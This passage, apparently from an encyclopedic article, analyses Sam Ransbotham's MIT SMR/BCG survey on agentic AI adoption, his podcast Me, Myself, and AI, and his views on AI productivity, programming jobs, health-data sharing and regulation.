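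Supervision versus autonomy is the hardest of the four to settle, because checking every output slows the agent down and removes much of the reason for using it. Chevron has a person review all output. The report recommends matching supervision to risk, with people reviewing decisions that affect customers, while agents work alone on low-risk tasks.

Finally, a company can retrofit agents into its existing processes or rebuild the processes around them. Rebuilding may achieve more, but it takes so long that the technology may change before the work is finished. The payroll company ADP tried to avoid the choice with a platform that lets it improve single tasks and also add new agents as tax rules change.

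The report then gives fairly concrete advice. Companies should set up central controls before they deploy agents, hold monthly reviews in which finance, IT and personnel departments can disagree, and create an "HR for agents" that tests, evaluates, retrains and retires them. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from interviews and reasoning. The survey did not measure whether companies that handled these tensions well performed better. Some interviewees, including executives at Microsoft, SAP and Alibaba.com, also had products to promote. Alibaba.com's president claimed that each of its agents could beat 90% of the people doing the same job, and the report repeats this claim without testing it.

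### How much authority AI has

The survey found less AI autonomy than the language around it suggests. Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, and 35% expected them to have it within three years. The figures for AI that works independently of people were 14% and 39%.

Ransbotham and colleagues presented the first of these changes as growth of 250%, which is correct but starts from a very small base. The rise was 25 percentage points, and about two-thirds of respondents still did not say they expected AI to have such authority. BCG's press release misreported the change as "250% more respondents" expecting AI to have greater authority, although the initial 10% were describing the present, not the future. Even among organisations that used agentic AI extensively, 79% were investing in AI that gives insights to a human decision-maker,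 compared with 54% investing in AI that decides and acts on its own.

In the report, 66% of organisations that used agentic AI extensively expected changes to their operating model and to people's roles, compared with 42% of those with no plans to adopt it. Elsewhere in the report, and in BCG's release, the 42% refers to organisations just beginning to use it. Among extensive users, 45% expected fewer layers of middle management and 29% expected to hire fewer entry-level staff. Agents may cause such changes, or companies that tend to reorganise may also adopt agents sooner.

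The same caution applies to the 95% of respondents at extensive users who said AI had improved their job satisfaction. The report does not give the size of this group. Respondents' fear that AI would take over some of their tasks rose between 2024 and 2025, but this got little attention. In 2024, 20% of all respondents had this fear, and in 2025 the figure was between 21% and 32% at every stage of adoption. The report emphasises the long decline in this fear since 2017.

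### Diffusion theory in a sidebar

A short sidebar in the report uses the theory of diffusion of innovations, which Ransbotham had studied earlier, to explain why agentic AI is spreading so fast. According to the theory, people adopt an innovation sooner if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their existing systems, is simple to try and has visible results. The report rates agentic AI highly on all four because it builds on generative AI that companies already use, needs little new equipment and saves time immediately. Chevron's chief data officer said that more than half of the company's workforce already had access to agents through a single vendor's platform.

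This is much looser than his academic security research, in which he fitted diffusion models to hundreds of millions of attack records. The report includes no measurements of the four qualities, and the source it cites is an Investopedia article. The Chevron example may also point to a different explanation. When a vendor adds agents to software that a company already owns, the company can become an "adopter" without having judged the new technology. The report makes this point a page earlier, where it says that companies adopt agents before they have a strategy because of vendors.

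### Comparison with other surveys

In *Firm Data on AI*, the economists Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Several of the researchers work at the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, but the figure is not an official statistic. It is close to the 72% in the MIT SMR and BCG survey, though the agreement may be partly luck because the economists asked about active use in four rich countries, while the MIT SMR figure includes pilots and covers 116 countries.

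The two surveys give very different impressions of what AI has achieved. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, and that the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. In the 2024 MIT SMR survey, even in the weakest group, 71% reported some revenue benefit. These findings can both be true, since a company can earn a little from AI without any visible change in output per worker. But the economists' survey is better evidence of how much AI has changed companies so far, because they asked about effects large enough to matter.

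The nearest comparison for agents is a survey by McKinsey, another consultancy. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) reported that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Scaling is a stricter test than adoption, so it makes sense that both of McKinsey's 2025 figures were below the 35% in the MIT SMR report. The split by size also suggests that a single average for all organisations hides considerable differences between large and small ones.

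### BCG's interest

BCG sells advice on AI and builds AI systems for clients. Three of the 2025 report's five authors worked there, and two of them helped lead its AI business in North America. The report concludes that the challenge of agentic AI is organisational, not technological, which is the kind of problem companies pay consultancies to solve.

Some evidence suggests that the conclusion was not shaped to suit BCG. Ransbotham had argued something similar about analytics in 2015, before the AI series began. The team also published years of flat adoption figures and the finding that only about one company in ten succeeded, though such bad news can also bring clients to a consultancy. BCG's interest probably matters less for the raw percentages than for their presentation, which included a figure of 250% growth and warnings about companies that fail to act.

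The November 2025 report appears to be the latest in the series, as no successor seems to have come out by early December 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reports* still featured it in April 2026. In September 2026, BCG published a study outside the MIT SMR series, *AI Is Starting to Pay Off*, in which almost half of companies were generating value with AI. Because the study is separate, that figure is not an update of the 11% from 2020.

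## The podcast and his public views on AI

### From research interviews to a podcast

*Me, Myself, and AI* grew out of the interviews for the MIT Sloan Management Review (MIT SMR) reports. Executives told Ransbotham many good stories, but perhaps one in ten fitted the theme of a report, and he had to discard the rest. Allison Ryder, the show's producer, suggested recording the conversations. Ransbotham recalled this in *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong*, a February 2024 bonus episode from MIT SMR, and called the show "a bit of a COVID baby".

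MIT SMR and BCG released the podcast's first two episodes on 20 October 2020, as Boston College reported. Ransbotham's co-host was Shervin Khodabandeh, a senior partner at BCG and one of the leaders of its AI business. The two had worked together on the reports since 2019. They had made about 60 episodes before they first met in person, at a World Bank event in December 2023.

Ransbotham and his co-host shared the hosting credit on MIT Sloan Management Review's (MIT SMR) *Me, Myself, and AI* (2020) until the summer of 2025. The episode notes for a bonus episode on 15 July 2025 still list both hosts and BCG. From the start of season 12, on 16 September, the notes list Ransbotham as the only host and MIT SMR as the only producer. They give no reason for the change. Some out-of-date biographies still call Ransbotham a co-host.

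By 1 June 2026, the show had released 118 episodes, including seven in its 13th season, plus 19 trailers and bonus items. Episodes were about 20 minutes long at first and now usually run about half an hour. Guests do not get the questions in advance, and most interviews end with a short rapid-fire round. When the show had two hosts, they also discussed each guest after the interview.

Most guests on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI* are executives who use AI at large companies. Others in 2024 and 2025 included the head of the Special Olympics; the actor Tye Sheridan, who co-founded a visual effects company; and Paul Romer, now Ransbotham's research partner. Later guests came from OpenAI, the US Department of Labor and the hamburger chain Wendy's.

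Ransbotham looks for stories that will last longer than the week's headlines, and he likes dull ones. In 2024 he had a working title for a book, *Beautifully Boring*. He explained the idea again in autumn 2025 to his former colleague Gerald Kane on *Design for Digital Takeover*, the Filene Research Institute's podcast for credit unions. He said that videos of jumping robots are fun to watch but don't affect his life, whereas it does affect him when a bank blocks fewer legitimate credit card payments.

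### Questioning an executive and an economist

In January 2025 the two hosts interviewed Ronald den Elzen, chief technology and digital officer of the brewer Heineken. Den Elzen told MIT Sloan Management Review that 95% of the value Heineken gets from AI comes from older methods, such as models that plan promotions or truck loads, rather than generative AI. He also said Heineken's local businesses had long defined their data in different ways, which made it hard to use one model everywhere.

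Ransbotham asked how Heineken divides its money between cleaning up data and building new models, and between traditional and generative AI. Den Elzen answered that the company has to do both. It would go out of business if it spent five years perfecting its old systems, he said, but if it built only new models, it would get stuck with incompatible data. A subcommittee of the executive team decides what comes first.

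That describes who decides, but not how they do it. Ransbotham seems to have noticed, because after the interview he told Khodabandeh that such a board is easy to describe on a podcast but must be hard to run, since somebody has to gather information on every project in one place. This was a good objection, but den Elzen was no longer there to answer it. Neither host asked how Heineken had arrived at the 95%.

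In the rapid-fire round, Ransbotham asked what limits AI and linked the answer to the difficulty of getting employees to use it. Den Elzen explained that Heineken now builds its models in three parts. The first breaks down past results in a way that somebody with 30 years at the company would recognise. The second lets employees try out choices, such as moving money from one brand or retailer to another. Only the third recommends a plan, by a method employees can't inspect, and by then they have some reason to trust it.

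Ransbotham found den Elzen refreshing because most guests come to talk about what went well. The podcast is therefore a good source of examples, but it doesn't reliably show how often AI projects succeed.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, was the guest on Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), released on 24 February. He argued that developers can use AI to automate existing work or to help people take on new tasks. His example was an electrician with a tool that reliably explains why unfamiliar equipment is malfunctioning. He said that automation by itself mostly benefits the owners of capital, while new tasks have generally been good for wages and employment. He thought the big AI companies were putting almost nothing into helping people take on new tasks.

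Ransbotham, now hosting alone, asked whether the electrician's tool would end up recommending whatever advertisers paid for. He also suggested that specialised tools might just take time, since nothing prevents anyone from training a model on an electrician's knowledge. Acemoglu replied that the necessary data does not exist and will not until people have property rights in data. He added that such tools do not fit the leading companies' business model.

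They also disagreed a little about errors. Acemoglu said that a tool for nurses that gave dangerous advice one time in a thousand would be unacceptable. Ransbotham wasn't sure, and remarked that half of all nursing students graduate in the bottom half of their class. He presumably meant that the tool should be compared with real nurses, not perfect ones. Acemoglu answered that this is why most nurses can't prescribe drugs or make emergency decisions.

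Ransbotham asked how much of the productivity problem was measurement, since the output of knowledge work is harder to count than widgets. Acemoglu thought people exaggerate the measurement problem. He said the number of US patents has quadrupled in 40 years, yet productivity is growing more slowly than it did from the 1950s to the 1970s. He added that economists also measured the benefits of antibiotics badly, but life expectancy still rose dramatically, and AI has produced nothing similar so far. Ransbotham said he was "bought in" and moved on to what individuals should do.

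He could have pressed harder here. Productivity growth slowed decades before generative AI existed, so a comparison with the 1950s says little about AI in particular. The episode's title also goes further than Acemoglu did, as he said only that no objective measure yet shows huge gains. His own forecast is small but above zero. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported his estimate that AI will add roughly 0.55% to total factor productivity over the next decade. (Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.)

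### Is the value of AI just hard to measure?

Ransbotham puts more weight on measurement than Acemoglu does. He discussed the measurement problem with the journalist Todd Bishop in GeekWire's *Finding signal in the AI noise* (25 November 2025) and compared AI with Wikipedia, whose articles he had studied as a researcher. Economists often use Wikipedia to illustrate this problem. Readers pay nothing for it, so it adds very little to GDP, however much they value it.

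Time savings can also go unnoticed. When Kane told Ransbotham that generative AI cut the time he spent on memos by about 70%, Ransbotham asked whether he was going home 30% earlier. Kane wasn't, because he had filled the time with other work. Ransbotham said the same was true of most people he had talked to.

Another difficulty is that the idea of what counts as AI keeps shifting, which had already made the survey's adoption figures harder to interpret. In Modern CTO's *MIT Sloan’s Guide to Navigating a New Age of AI*, an interview about the November 2025 report, Ransbotham joked that the people of Salem two hundred years ago would have burned you as a witch for a quill with a spell checker, which nobody now thinks of as AI. He told Kane that in one of his surveys, close to two-thirds of respondents first said they did not use AI. About half of them changed their answer within a question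 or two, once the survey named specific technologies.

He also told Modern CTO that the team surveys a fairly stable group each year, and that the people in it tend to be more interested in technology than most. The stable group makes the trend over time more believable, but the level of AI use in the surveys is probably higher than at an ordinary company because of the group's interest in technology. He said the question of whether agentic AI is more like a tool or a coworker, which produced the report's most quoted figure, was "a little bit of a last-minute thought".

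Measurement problems can hide small gains more easily than large ones. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on productivity at their own firm, and an executive doesn't need national statistics to notice that a team is getting much more done. But the survey asked about the previous three years, so it could miss a recent improvement, and Acemoglu first made his forecast in 2024. Neither can show whether productivity picked up in the second half of 2026.

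### The "race to mediocre"

Ransbotham also worries about the quality of what people make with AI. The phrase "race to mediocre" comes from the GeekWire conversation, and he explained his reasons more fully to Modern CTO. He said that AI tools get people to average very quickly, but that no company sets out to be average, and that it takes experience to see where a tool has gone wrong.

His interviewer, Joel Beasley, gave the example of asking an AI tool to compare two cameras. Having built many recording studios, Beasley noticed that it was using the specifications of an older model. Ransbotham said he would have had no way of knowing. Beasley's knowledge came from years of work, and Ransbotham was not sure that people who start their careers with AI will gain the same kind of knowledge. AI may seem to give them a head start but leave them dependent on it. He told Acemoglu that AI disappoints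 him on subjects he knows, though it impresses him on others.

He explained the wider effect with some simple economics. A student used to need ten hours to write an essay that a teacher could read in ten minutes. Now the student needs one minute, but the teacher still needs ten. When producing something takes so little effort, people produce far more of it, and readers have to work out whether any of it is good. Beasley suggested that the teacher should use AI too, and Ransbotham admitted that he had set himself up for that reply.

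He and Bishop discussed AI in the classroom, including a new digital divide and what separates people who use AI well from those who don't. In a companion episode, Me, Myself, and AI's *Creating More, Not Less, With AI* (2025), they also talked about students who use AI in exams. His point about experience suggests one way a divide could arise, since students who already know a subject can correct the tool, while the others have to accept its answers. But these are a teacher's impressions, and he has not published measurements of the gap.

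But getting to average is a big improvement for anyone who starts below it, and plenty of work only needs to be adequate. Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School, a guest in March 2025, has studied how AI might help people with intermediate skills, such as shop managers, work more efficiently and enjoy their jobs more.

### Cheaper code and programmers' jobs

Ransbotham expects AI to lead to an "explosion" in technical work, although the jobs will change and involve more checking of what AI produces. Many people expect AI to eliminate programming jobs, but he told Modern CTO that he was "on the record as being completely the opposite". When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and every company has a list of software projects that it can't yet afford. If AI lowers the cost, more of these projects become worth doing.

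The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on how much demand grows:

programmers needed = number of projects × programmers needed per project

If AI halves the labour in a typical project, companies will need more programmers only if they do more than twice as many projects. If it cuts the labour by 90%, they must do more than ten times as many. A long list of postponed projects shows that demand will grow, but not that it will grow this much.

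Checking AI's output may not give programmers enough work either. In the same interview, Ransbotham complained that AI tools invent functions that don't exist, and wished they would check their answers before giving them. Beasley replied that some systems already had several agents correcting one another. If that works well, AI will take over much of the oversight that Ransbotham expects programmers to do. This is probably the strongest objection to his forecast, and it fits Acemoglu's warning that automation leaves workers with fewer tasks unless new tasks replace the ones they lose.

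Beginners look most at risk. In Ransbotham's 2025 survey, 29% of respondents at the organizations that use agentic AI most expected to hire fewer entry-level staff. The survey covered all occupations and asked only about expectations, so this result does not refute him. He gave no employment figures for programmers. Figures from late 2026 onwards would be the best test of his view, because coding tools have become far more capable since he spoke.

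### Health records and a law from 1996

Ransbotham's most detailed proposal concerns the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law that protects medical records. He told Modern CTO that the law's balance between privacy and the benefits of sharing data dates from 1996, when machine learning could do much less with the data.

He was testing this with X-rays by training several generations of algorithms on increasingly large sets of records and comparing their performance. Algorithms of the kind available in 1996 stopped improving after a relatively small number of records, while newer ones kept getting better. If this pattern holds, restrictions on sharing now harm patients more than they did when Congress passed the law. The harm may be greatest for small groups of patients, who are poorly represented even in a set of 10,000 records.

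Ransbotham thinks more data sharing should perhaps be the default, but he did not propose a specific change to the law and said several times that he only wanted to reopen the discussion. Beasley objected that people mostly fear what an insurer might do with their data. Ransbotham agreed that nobody can take data back once it is out, but said that methods for sharing it anonymously had improved greatly.

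The results with X-rays suggest that the benefits of sharing have grown, but that is only half of the argument. The harm from a leak may have grown too, because better algorithms can also help someone work out whose records they are. Ransbotham said he would like privacy protection to work 98 or 99% of the time and would not insist on 100%. If a system held the records of 300 million people, a 1% failure rate would expose three million of them.

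He defended this standard by pointing out that a single death caused by a self-driving car makes headlines, while human drivers in the United States kill about 39,000 people a year, and he said that is the number to beat. His complaint about headlines is fair, but the right comparison is deaths per mile, because people drive far more miles than self-driving cars do.

### Limits, regulation and risk

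In autumn 2025 Kane asked Ransbotham whether he believed predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, by 2030. He did not, and told Filene Research Institute that developers solve the easiest problems first, so people should expect diminishing returns. Machines are very good at narrow jobs, such as detecting stress in a caller's voice, but he thought people would remain far better at narrowing down messy problems for quite some time. Kane also doubted the date but pointed out that AI was still improving steadily with more computing power and data. A year later, there is little sign of the slowdown that Ransbotham expected.

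His comments on regulation are brief and mixed. He told Modern CTO that he is reassured by how well society has managed earlier technologies, and cited food safety and nuclear technology as examples of successful rules. He said there had been no big nuclear explosion since 1945, presumably meaning in war, since countries later tested much larger bombs. In February 2026 he tentatively suggested to Acemoglu that market forces might "do a better job of aligning incentives than regulation", and asked what regulation could do about non-physical goods. Acemoglu said that some rules are essential, for instance for AI that gives medical advice, and that governments should also steer the industry towards tools that help workers. Ransbotham called this "a moment of hope".

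He has said very little in these interviews about AI escaping human control, and nothing about catastrophic risk. He came closest in the conversation with Kane, when he predicted an internet where machines mostly deal with other machines and added that there are "a lot of issues with control", without naming any.
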